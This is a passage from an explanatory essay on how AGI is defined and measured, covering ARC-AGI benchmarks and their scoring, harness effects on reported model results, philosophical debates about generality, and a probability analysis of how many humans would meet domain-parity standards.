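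ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format of ARC-AGI-1 but uses harder rules, often several at once. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve a puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize tested more than 400 people and kept a puzzle only if at least two people solved it in two attempts or fewer. Margondai and colleagues cite a success rate of 62% across 13,405 attempts. "Solvable by humans" therefore means that some people solved each puzzle, not that a typical person could solve them all.

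A released version of o3 scored 3% on the new puzzles in April 2025, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. In December, ARC Prize reported scores of 37.6% for the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% for a system that repeatedly refined Gemini 3 Pro's answers. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 89.2%.

ARC Prize suspects that training on similar puzzles explains part of this rise. A developer can have a model invent and solve puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that worked, repeating this millions of times. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper also reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. These are the colors ARC-AGI uses for those numbers, but the model had received the puzzles as grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC-AGI or colors. This is good evidence that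 the model had trained on material about the puzzles, but not that the training was deliberate or that it accounts for most of the score.

Keeping a test's puzzles private prevents a developer from training a system on the answers, but the developer can still use the strategy Chollet described by training it on a million puzzles of the same type.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaces puzzles with short games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo command and a click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The games use no words, numbers or cultural conventions, such as green for "go".

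Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The 110 private games are harder and deliberately different, which should reduce the benefit of practicing on the public set. The designers checked that two games were different by testing whether a single program less than half as long as two separate solutions could solve both.

ARC Prize recruited 486 members of the public in San Francisco to try 414 candidate games. Ten people attempted each game, which could qualify only if at least two of them completed every level on their first encounter. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

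The score depends on the number of actions a player takes, because a system that tries everything at random may finish a level without understanding it. If the human baseline for level $l$ is $h_l$ actions and the system takes $a_l$, its score for that level is

$$S_l = \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

and an unfinished level scores zero. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. There is a small bonus for beating the baseline, but a system can't reach 100% in a game without finishing it. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the score is

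$$\frac{1S_1 + 2S_2 + 3S_3 + 4S_4 + 5S_5}{15}$$

Suppose a system matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score is $(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 \times 0.25 + 0)/15$, or about 47%, although it completed four of the five levels. The final result averages the scores from all games, so a result of 60% does not mean that a system solved 60% of the games.

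The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level. Excluding people who gave up makes it a stricter standard than the median of everyone who tried.

### GPT-6 Astra and later models

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 30.2%. GPT-6 Astra followed in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the games) and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own memory features.

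The standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after each move and keeps only the notes the model writes. OpenAI's adapter preserves the reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. This made such a difference that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". Whether or not such software counts as part of the system, a comparison should use the same harness for both models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the standard harness. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, about eight times Sol's score.

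With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model has understood how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. Astra kept track of the games in its own compact notation. One note recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, the direction the player was facing and that the player was carrying nothing.

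Newer models have improved on both results. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with its adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best result with the standard harness, 81.2%. On ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November.

The table shows how much faster AI systems reached 85% on each version of the benchmark than on the one before. It uses 85% because that was the threshold for the grand prize in the ARC-AGI-2 competition.

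| Version | Released | An early AI score | A score above 85% | Time from release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 20% (2020 competition) | 87.5% (o3, December 2024) | About 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3% (o3, April 2025) | 89.2% (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) | 15 months at most |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra with adapter, September 2026) | Less than 6 months |

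Small open systems are catching up too. Competition entries must run offline on limited hardware, and the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. The best entry on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system with similar results. For each game, its agents test guesses about the rules with short bursts of actions, then save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files.

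### Why a perfect score is not proof of AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove that a system had this ability, and it repeated this after Astra's result. Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet."

ARC Prize builds its tests from tasks that people find easy and current AI finds hard, because they expose what it calls the residual gap between AI and people. A system that fails such a test therefore lacks something that people have. In *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize called its human results "the receipt" for its claim that AGI had not arrived. A system that passes has closed one gap, but others may remain. ARC Prize acknowledges that the ARC-AGI-3 games, unlike much of the real world, have a narrow format, fixed rules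 and definite goals.

Chollet has suggested that the series will end, and AGI will be here, when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. The plans for ARC-AGI-4 are puzzling by that standard. Faisal reports that ARC Prize hopes to release it in early 2027 and wants it to test whether AI can create new ideas instead of applying known ones. The new test will continue the series if ordinary people can do the tasks easily, but if the tasks require a degree of invention that few people have, a machine's failure will no longer show that it learns less well than people do.

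The score also leaves out part of Chollet's definition. His formula counts everything a system knew beforehand, while ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions during the game. A model can train on an enormous amount of text and code, think for as long as its budget allows, and still appear efficient because it makes few moves. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that test set, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses. Astra's 96% score shows that it needs little experience of a new game, but doesn't measure how much experience it needed overall.

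### Are grid games too narrow?

All three versions of Chollet's tests use colored grids, so a skeptic can apply his own argument to them. Solving abstract grid puzzles may be just another skill that developers can produce with enough training data.

The best evidence that a higher score doesn't mean a broader system comes from very small programs. ARC Prize gave a 2025 award to the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with about 7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with many billions in leading language models. It solved about 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2. Faisal mentions a network of 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2. Both did much better on ARC-AGI-2 than o3 had in April 2025, yet o3 could also write code and discuss history, while these networks could do little except grid puzzles.

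Astra's other results also give the skeptic some support. TNW reports that it scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, a combination of many tests run by Artificial Analysis, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. An eightfold improvement at learning unfamiliar games therefore came with no overall improvement on a broad set of other tasks. AGI Society lists 59.3% for Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of complex professional work. But Chollet's distinction would also predict these results. If learning and skill are different, a model can get much better at one while the other stays the same.

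ARC Prize replies that the format is deliberately narrow. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as a lowest common denominator of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, which real work also demands. Removing language and specialist knowledge makes it harder for a system to succeed by recalling what it has read. ARC Prize can also cite the record of ARC-AGI-1, where scores stayed low for years as ordinary language models grew, then rose sharply with o3, shortly before reasoning models became useful as coding agents.

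This is a good reason to use the games to expose weaknesses, since a model that can't learn a game that members of the public learn in eight minutes will probably struggle with some other unfamiliar tasks too. It gives less support for inferring breadth from success. Success can transfer badly even between ARC Prize's own games, as one of its experiments shows. A harness that researchers had developed on three public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on yet another, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

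The games also don't test some kinds of learning, such as learning from a teacher, acquiring a physical skill or remembering next month what was learned today. In Frieder's system, all learning during the test takes place in the model's context and files, and the model's weights do not change. A model that, like GPT-5, cannot store long-term memories could master all 55 games in a day and have to relearn them all the next day.

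A broader test could draw new tasks from several areas, such as an invented language, an unfamiliar company's procedures and a new piece of laboratory equipment. Human beginners and AI systems would get the same amount of practice, and the testers would check weeks later what each had retained. The learning standard makes it harder to prepare for a particular task, but the testers would still have to choose which areas the tasks come from.

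## The view that no single standard of breadth is correct

Every standard so far depends on someone's choice of tasks, domains or occupations, and some critics think no choice is correct. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that people are specialists themselves and therefore a poor model of generality. Others argue on mathematical grounds that competence is always relative to a particular mix of tasks. There is also a political argument that a standard reflects the values and interests of whoever chooses it.

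### Human intelligence as a specialty

In December 2025, as he was leaving Meta, LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence." His main example, reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, is chess. A good player has to search a huge tree of possible continuations, and human memory is too small to search it well. In an interview, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he adds that a $30 gadget can beat most of us at chess, and that computers long ago overtook people at filling in logarithm tables and solving integrals. People are good at what helped their ancestors survive. In Sullivan (2025), *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?*, LeCun says people feel general only because they can't imagine the problems beyond them.

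LeCun and three co-authors developed the argument against calling humans general in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). Some people call humans general because an educated adult can do many different things. LeCun and his co-authors reply that most such adults cannot play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. Others call humans general because a person can specialize in almost anything, from medicine to plumbing. Against this view, the paper uses the example of Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. He shows how far a human can adapt to chess, but he is good only in comparison with other people, since it is not particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better.

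Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system must specialize to some degree. But he regards the brain as an approximate Turing machine (an idealized computer that can run any program), so he thinks it could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Although people play chess imperfectly, he was more impressed that they invented it with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

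Goldfeder and colleagues respond that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. They are right that the appeal to Turing machines doesn't help much, since an ordinary laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, even without a program that can learn. Hassabis's remark about inventing chess is more persuasive, because people do something here that chess programs don't. It supports a comparative meaning of "general", in which people are far more general than a calculator without being universal. Sullivan reports that many researchers in AI and neuroscience answer LeCun in this way.

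The two men disagree less about breadth than their language suggests. LeCun told his interviewer that he had no doubt machines would one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, and that he objects to "the word general." His argument therefore does not rule out a standard that requires machines to match people in every domain, as long as it is not called "general."

### Adaptable specialists

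Goldfeder and colleagues think the name matters because a field's goal affects what its members build. If researchers believe that people are general, they may aim only to imitate people. Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. Such a system could adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks they can't. Progress would be measured by how fast the system learns new tasks.

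The case for specialized systems rests on limited resources. A system with a fixed amount of energy has less for each task as it takes on more of them. Training on several tasks together can also make a model worse at some of them, which researchers call negative transfer. AlphaFold greatly improved the prediction of protein shapes because its designers built and trained it for that job, and Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry would do as well.

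Tiny specialized networks beat the general-purpose model o3 on the grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, so specialization can save a great deal of computing. But newer general-purpose models have since solved nearly all the puzzles. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that some large models are internally specialized, because they route each input to a subset of their parameters. However, if one system contains many specialists and chooses well among them, a test of breadth should credit it for all of them.

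The proposal also requires more breadth than most definitions of AGI, because an adaptable specialist must be able to learn to beat people at *any* task. The specialist need not have all the skills at once, so the proposal is close to Chollet's idea of efficient learning.

Like other standards, it also leaves someone to choose the tasks on which to measure speed. Suppose System A learns accounting in 1 hour and welding in 100, while System B needs 30 hours for each. With equal weights, B is faster, at an average of 30 hours against 50.5. If accounting gets 90% of the weight, A is faster, at an average of 10.9 hours. The paper limits the tasks outside the human range to those with "utility", but leaves the definition of utility to other work.

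### Competence relative to a mix of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "this system is an AGI" is an incomplete statement, rather as "this town is 50 miles away" is incomplete until one knows from where. The complete statement has the form

$$\text{AGI}(A \mid \mathcal{T}, \mu, \Pi, B)$$

- $A$ is the system.
- $\mathcal{T}$ is the family of tasks.
- $\mu$ is the distribution of tasks, meaning how likely each one is to come up.
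- $\Pi$ is the measure of performance, here a score from 0 to 1.
- $B$ is the budget of computing, memory, practice, time and tools.

The statement is true if the system meets nine conditions. The one for breadth is

$$P_{\tau \sim \mu}\big(\Pi(\tau, A; B) \ge \theta\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

In words, if an evaluator draws a task $\tau$ at random from the mix, the system must reach the threshold score $\theta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the tolerated failure rate. This is the task-range rule with each task weighted by how often it occurs. The other conditions cover learning within a task, transferring learning from earlier tasks, combining tasks, coping with small changes, pursuing high-level goals, benefiting from tools, judging one's own chance of success, and respecting constraints.

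Suppose a law office tolerates failure on 5% of its tasks. Its AI handles typed documents well but fails whenever a document is handwritten, which happens in 2% of tasks. The AI meets the condition. Then a new client arrives with boxes of old letters, and handwritten documents replace a random 3.1% of the workload. The failure rate is now

$$0.969 \times 2\% + 3.1\% \approx 5.04\%$$

and the AI no longer qualifies, although nothing about it has changed.

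Majumdar concludes that "arbitrarily small" shifts in the mix can remove the property, but his theorem doesn't support so strong a claim because it covers only shifts larger than the tolerated failure rate. In the law office, the AI loses the property only if its share of failures rises by more than three percentage points, which a smaller shift in the mix can't cause. An arbitrarily small shift could remove the property only from a system already at its failure limit. A related theorem on robustness states that a guarantee fails if some change to the tasks makes the system do worse on any share of them, but the proof works only when the tolerance is zero. If the office accepts trouble with 5% of tasks, a change that harms 1% of them doesn't break the guarantee.

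His simpler results are more secure. Any system that does some tasks well and others badly will look competent under one mix of tasks and incompetent under another. If an evaluator requires a guarantee for every possible mix, the guaranteed average is the system's score on its worst task, because one possible mix contains only that task. A system that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 on three tasks is therefore guaranteed an average of only 0.1.

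### No free lunch

The "no free lunch" theorems show that no method of learning or search is best for every problem. LeCun, Goldfeder and colleagues, and Majumdar all cite them against the idea that a standard could avoid naming a mix of tasks by requiring a system that can learn anything.

A small example shows why. Suppose there are four kinds of berry, each either safe or poisonous, which makes 16 possible patterns. A learner finds out about three kinds and has to guess the fourth. Whatever it has seen, exactly two patterns are still possible, one in which the fourth berry is safe and one in which it is poisonous. Any guess is right in one and wrong in the other. If $f$ stands for a pattern, the average accuracy over all 16 is therefore

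$$\frac{1}{16}\sum_{f} \text{accuracy}(f) = \frac{1}{2}$$

for every learner, whether it is a botanist or a coin. A learner that expects similar berries to have similar effects will do better in worlds where they do, and worse by the same amount in worlds where they don't.

The result depends on counting all 16 patterns equally. In the real world, related plants are often alike, so the botanist does better. Most possible rules are random noise that nobody needs to learn. The theorems show that a learner must make assumptions, and that no assumptions suit every conceivable world. They don't limit how many of the problems people actually face a single learner could master, because those problems share a lot of structure. Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence avoids the result too, because it gives simple environments more weight than complex ones.

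### What remains once someone names the tasks

Majumdar does not claim that progress in AI is an illusion. Once someone specifies the tasks, their mix, the score and the budget, the claim that a system is broad enough is true or false, and evidence can bear on it. If the law office draws 1,000 tasks at random and the AI fails 20, the true failure rate is probably between about 1% and 3%, below the 5% limit. The office could also publish how far the mix would have to move before the verdict changed. That margin is about three percentage points here, but would be nearly zero for a system that failed 4.9% of the time.

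His most dramatic theorem is that no program can inspect the code of every possible system and always correctly decide whether it is an AGI. He infers that an AI can't certify its own generality either, and that plans for self-improvement that depend on such a certificate are misconceived. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which sets a similar limit on checking what programs do in general. Engineers still test software despite that limit, because they need good evidence about one program rather than a method that works for every program. The theorem also probably doesn't apply to tests with a finite list of tasks and a time limit, because an evaluator can run the system on every task.

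Majumdar's framework requires a mix of tasks but gives no reason to prefer one mix to another. It also doesn't require a human comparison group, since he considers "human-level" a sociological comparison and not a definition.

### Values and the power to set a threshold

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the choice of standard depends partly on values. Counting an ability as part of intelligence means judging it desirable, and people with different aims for society will judge differently. Weighting tasks by wages, for example, is a decision about what matters, even if the designer considers it a technical detail.

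They describe six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse. A shared word can hide disagreement about goals, and vague goals lead to claims that no experiment could refute. Researchers may present political choices as technical ones, or adopt a goal because it attracts money or attention. They give OpenAI's economic definition as an example of a goal adopted this way, and they worry that Chollet's puzzles encourage a race for high scores. The fifth trap, which they call generality debt, is relying on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. They count eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system can do and its success on data it has never seen. The sixth is that a few well-funded groups set goals for systems that are supposed to serve everyone.

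They recommend pursuing many specific goals and involving more disciplines and communities in choosing them. They also consider the alternative of defining AGI better. They grant that Morris and colleagues avoid some of the traps, and they can't rule out that someone will avoid them all. But they note that people often want AGI as a goal because it would unite the field behind a single vision, which conflicts with having many goals. They also expect the hype around the term to overwhelm even a careful definition.

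This is a good argument about research agendas, since a team that wants to detect cancer earlier doesn't need to decide what AGI is. The claim that talk of AGI makes the traps worse is less certain. The paper supports it with examples, but vague experiments and races for high scores are common throughout machine learning. Even if researchers dropped AGI as a goal, people would still need to describe broad systems once they exist. A government that wants special rules for such systems, for example, will have to decide which ones the rules cover.

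In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, J. E. Aguilera Briones sorted definitions of AGI into five families by what each counts as an achievement, and added the position that no threshold is possible. Aguilera Briones then applied each to a claim common in 2023–2025, that existing systems were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| Family | What counts | Verdict on the claim |
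|---|---|---|
| Performance | Beating people on a set of tasks | Yes, if one accepts the chosen tasks as broad enough |
| Economic | Replacing human labor | Undecided without evidence of broad replacement |
| Levels of capability | Place on a scale of depth and breadth | No, only "Emerging" |
| Psychometric | Parity across a whole profile of abilities | No, because of gaps such as long-term memory |
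| Skill acquisition | Efficient learning of new tasks | No, because of low scores on ARC-AGI-2 |
| No threshold | Nothing | Declines to give one |

Definitions in the performance and psychometric families can both use "a well-educated adult" as the standard and still disagree, because performance definitions require success on many tasks, while psychometric definitions require matching that adult in every domain. The claim sounds convincing partly because it makes the demanding comparison to a well-educated adult without requiring a match in every domain.

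Aguilera Briones acknowledges that one person chose the definitions, grouped them, wrote the test claim and gave all the scores. No one has yet checked whether other evaluators would agree. The verdicts are also based on different systems, from the chatbots of 2023 to GPT-5, and the low ARC-AGI-2 scores are now badly out of date. These limitations don't affect the main finding much, because the families of definitions would still give different verdicts on any system with excellent skills and no lasting memory.

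Aguilera Briones also asks who wrote each definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies it, who can check it, and who may change it. OpenAI and Microsoft could renegotiate the AGI clause in their contract when it no longer suited them. A country that copies a company's threshold into its laws has no part in such negotiations. The paper's example is Latin America, where 19 countries produce about 6.6% of the world's output but receive 1.12% of global investment in AI. Such countries need not write their own definitions, but they need people who can examine an imported one and refuse a change to it. The paper recognizes that a definition isn't wrong just because whoever wrote it gains from the verdict, but that interest is a reason to have someone else certify the verdict.

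### Vague boundaries and real differences

The term "AGI" may still mark a real difference even if nobody can say exactly where AGI begins. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares this to driving to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. A driver coming from Los Angeles can't name the moment she arrives, and maps differ on whether the region includes Santa Cruz. But she is certainly outside it when she sets out and inside it when she parks in downtown San Francisco.

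A pocket calculator is not an AGI by any of these standards. A system that matched skilled people at every cognitive task, learned new ones as quickly and remembered them a year later would satisfy nearly all of them. The exact share of tasks required, or a shift of three percentage points in the mix, matters only for systems near a boundary. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from the lack of a sharp line that there is nothing to discuss.

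The comparison with a driver works less well for the uneven systems that exist now. The driver is getting closer according to any map, but an AI can improve enormously at mathematics without getting closer to parity in memory. The standards then differ on both where to draw the line and which improvements count as progress toward it.

Different uses also place different demands on a standard. Aguilera Briones judges definitions by how well they settle public disputes, but notes that a forecaster needs one that follows measurable trends, and that a safety regulator may want a threshold that triggers too early rather than too late. Colleagues who only need a common vocabulary can use a vague standard, but a law or contract needs an exact threshold because it determines when someone's duties begin. Drafters therefore have to choose a standard and set the threshold, even if another choice would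 have been just as reasonable.

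## Whether people would pass, and the claim that AI already does

Some people think the exact threshold hardly matters any more because AI has already crossed every reasonable one. Their main argument is that no individual excels in every domain, yet we call people generally intelligent, so we shouldn't require more of a machine.

### The claims, from 2023 to 2026

The claim that AI is already generally intelligent dates from 2023, when Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, listed five ways in which chatbots such as ChatGPT were general. The models could discuss any topic that people had written about online, do many kinds of task, handle images and sound as well as text, converse in dozens of languages, and follow instructions for tasks they had not trained on. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig considered the last ability the most important, because earlier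 programs did only the tasks engineers had prepared them for, however many there were, whereas anyone could give a chatbot a new task by describing it. The models also invented court cases and made simple arithmetic mistakes. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared them to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognized as the first general-purpose electronic computer, even though later computers far surpassed it in speed, memory and reliability.

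A week later, in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus (2023) described the essay as one of many premature announcements going back to the 1960s, when Marvin Minsky apparently believed that computer vision could be solved in a summer.

Agüera y Arcas has kept his view. He told Musser that predicting the next word takes so much knowledge of the world that a system that masters language also gains a much broader capacity. He accepts that people are different, since someone with brain damage can lose language and still do math or play chess. Anyone who thinks generality requires no particular level of performance should agree with him. Most definitions of AGI do require one, though, and in 2023 he and Norvig conceded that a model that could pass a law exam was not fully qualified to be a lawyer.

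In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. It makes the stronger claim, about depth as well as breadth. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes how they sort the evidence into three tiers. The first requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second requires gold-medal results at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever make. The four think the leading models have reached the first two tiers. Chen concludes that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

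Many of their answers to objections, some of which Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes, point to people with the same limitation. They compare language models' invented facts to people's false memories. They answer the objection that the models have no bodies by citing Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. When the objection is that models need far more examples than a child does, they reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year.

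These comparisons are good evidence that none of the limitations rules out general intelligence by itself. But each person in them has only one limitation, and a model may have all of them at once. Hawking, for example, could hardly move, but he could learn a new idea from a few examples and remember it a month later.

The September 2026 claims came with less argument. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, saying that most people might place the threshold at the previous model, at Astra or at the next one. He added that OpenAI had once expected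 a moment that everyone would recognize as AGI, but that hadn't happened.

Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived." The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that he gave no definition, and that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and sells the chips that trained Astra. Huang had already told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March that "we've achieved AGI", but Fortune (2026) reports that Fridman had offered an unusual definition, an AI that could start a technology business and grow it to be worth $1 billion. Huang added that the business wouldn't have to stay that valuable. If his March claim was correct, AGI arrived before Astra, unless he was using a different definition by September.

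Nvidia's stake in the claim doesn't make it false, but neither executive offered a standard that anyone could check. The case that AGI has arrived therefore rests mostly on the *Nature* comment and its argument about people.

### How many people would pass

No one is an expert in every domain. Domain parity at the median is a much lower standard, because a person has to beat only half of the comparison group in each domain. Someone chosen at random from that group has a one in two chance of doing so in any one domain.

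Suppose there are ten domains and a person's rank in one says nothing about her rank in the others. Her chance of beating the median in all ten is then

$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1{,}024}$$

Human abilities are positively correlated, however, so this estimate is too pessimistic. If the scores are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and so does any weighted sum of them) and every pair of domains has a correlation of 0.5, the chance is exactly 1 in 11.

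Draw eleven independent numbers, $X_0, X_1, \dots, X_{10}$, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Let the person's score in domain $i$ be

$$Z_i = \frac{X_i - X_0}{\sqrt{2}} \qquad i = 1, \dots, 10$$

Each score has mean 0, which is also the median, and variance $(1+1)/2 = 1$. Any two scores share only $X_0$, so their correlation is $1/2$, as required. Means, variances and correlations determine a jointly normal distribution, so these ten scores have the same joint distribution as any other ten that fit the description. The person beats the median in domain $i$ when $X_i$ is greater than $X_0$. She beats it in all ten only when $X_0$ is the lowest of the eleven numbers, and each of the eleven is equally likely to be the lowest.

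In a country with 200 million adults, about 18 million would pass. The correlation of 0.5 is a round assumption, and real correlations differ between pairs of domains. If the common correlation were higher, more people would pass, but never more than half, because half of all adults fail in the first domain alone.

The proof also gives the chance of every other result. $X_0$ is equally likely to hold any of the eleven places in the order, so a person is as likely to beat the median in no domains as in five or in ten. Even if the rule required only eight domains out of ten, 8 people in 11 would fail.

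For a level other than the median, let $z$ be the score at that percentile, $\varphi$ the bell curve and $\Phi(x)$ the share of it that lies below $x$. The share of people who reach the level in all ten domains is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(x)\,\big[1 - \Phi(x + \sqrt{2}\,z)\big]^{10}\,dx$$

which a computer can work out numerically.

| Level to reach in all ten domains | People who pass if domains are independent | People who pass if every pair correlates at 0.5 |
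|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 1 in 10 billion | 0.2% |
| Median | 0.1% | 9% |
| 25th percentile | 6% | 31% |
| 10th percentile | 35% | 60% |
| 5th percentile | 60% | 75% |
| 1st percentile | 90% | 93% |

The argument from human unevenness is very strong against a standard of excellence in every domain, and fairly strong against a median standard. It would be odd to call a level "human" if ten people in eleven fell short of it. The argument doesn't work against the standards near the bottom of the table, because most people pass them.

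There is also a case for holding a machine to a standard that most individuals fail, because people rarely have to do everything alone. A hospital can employ a doctor who is bad at statistics and a statistician who can't treat patients. An individual is the right comparison when the question is whether a machine has the kind of intelligence that a person has. But if the question is whether one system could do whatever people can do, it should be compared with all of them together, even though no individual would pass.

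### Nine domains as evidence about the tenth

Chen and his colleagues also point out that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than the models have already provided. That is true, but the same calculation suggests why we are right to. With correlations of 0.5, the chance of beating the median in nine domains is 1 in 10, by the same proof with ten numbers instead of eleven. Someone who has beaten it in nine therefore beats it in the tenth with probability

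$$\frac{1/11}{1/10} = \frac{10}{11}$$

If the domains were independent, the probability would still be one half after the nine successes. Because human abilities are correlated, a few conversations with a person are good evidence about their untested abilities. The inference is much weaker for a machine such as GPT-5, which Hendrycks and colleagues gave full marks for mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories.

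In the discussion at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that when we infer intelligence from what someone says, part of our evidence is that the speaker is a human being with an ordinary brain, and that using this evidence isn't a bias. He also denies that behavior alone could ever be enough to show intelligence. In principle, a big enough table could list a good reply to every possible typed conversation, and a machine that looked up its replies there would have no intelligence.

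The table is a good counterexample to the idea that intelligence simply *is* good output, but it is much less useful as a guide to real systems. The table would have to be larger than the visible universe, as Maudlin acknowledges, and a model that solves a puzzle written yesterday can't have looked up the answer. Someone who wants to know whether a system can do a job can't test it on every task, so information about how the system works helps predict how it would do on the untested ones.

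Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a similar complaint in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, their reply to the *Nature* comment. They recall a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and could then sort pictures they had never seen, but nobody concluded that pigeons reason flexibly. They also describe a study that compared how people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident ratings anyway. Comparing only the ratings would have missed this difference, which matters a great deal to anyone who relies on the ratings.

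Their historical argument is less convincing. They say that recent claims weaken the original meaning of AGI, and they cite Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as the standard that current systems fail to meet. But that definition doesn't depend on how an agent achieves its goals, so it doesn't support the demand for the right inner process. They also rely on dated analyses, from 2023, to show that AI can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical occupation.

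### Parity as a floor

Even given this calculation, one could reply to Chen and his colleagues with a weaker standard. Parity with the median may be too strict, but a standard could set a low minimum in every domain and allow any amount of unevenness above it. If the minimum is the 1st percentile, at least 90% of people meet it in all ten domains, however their scores correlate, because 1% fail in each domain and together they make up at most 10% of the population. A system that falls below the minimum in any domain lacks something that nearly everyone has.

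Long-term memory is the obvious example. An adult who could remember nothing new from one week to the next would be far below the 1st percentile, and GPT-5's score of zero for storage indicates roughly that condition. Burnell and colleagues expect a weakness this serious to matter in real-world tasks. A personal assistant who forgot every client overnight would soon lose the job, even if she were very good at mathematics.

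Some people do fall below the floor, however. David Duffy, another participant in the Daily Nous discussion, compares the gaps in language models to neurological illness, such as the memory loss of Korsakoff's syndrome. He doesn't think a patient with such deficits stops being generally intelligent, and that seems right. A floor at the 1st percentile in each of ten domains would exclude 7% of people if scores in every pair of domains correlated at 0.5, and many of them would have ordinary minds apart from one severe weakness.

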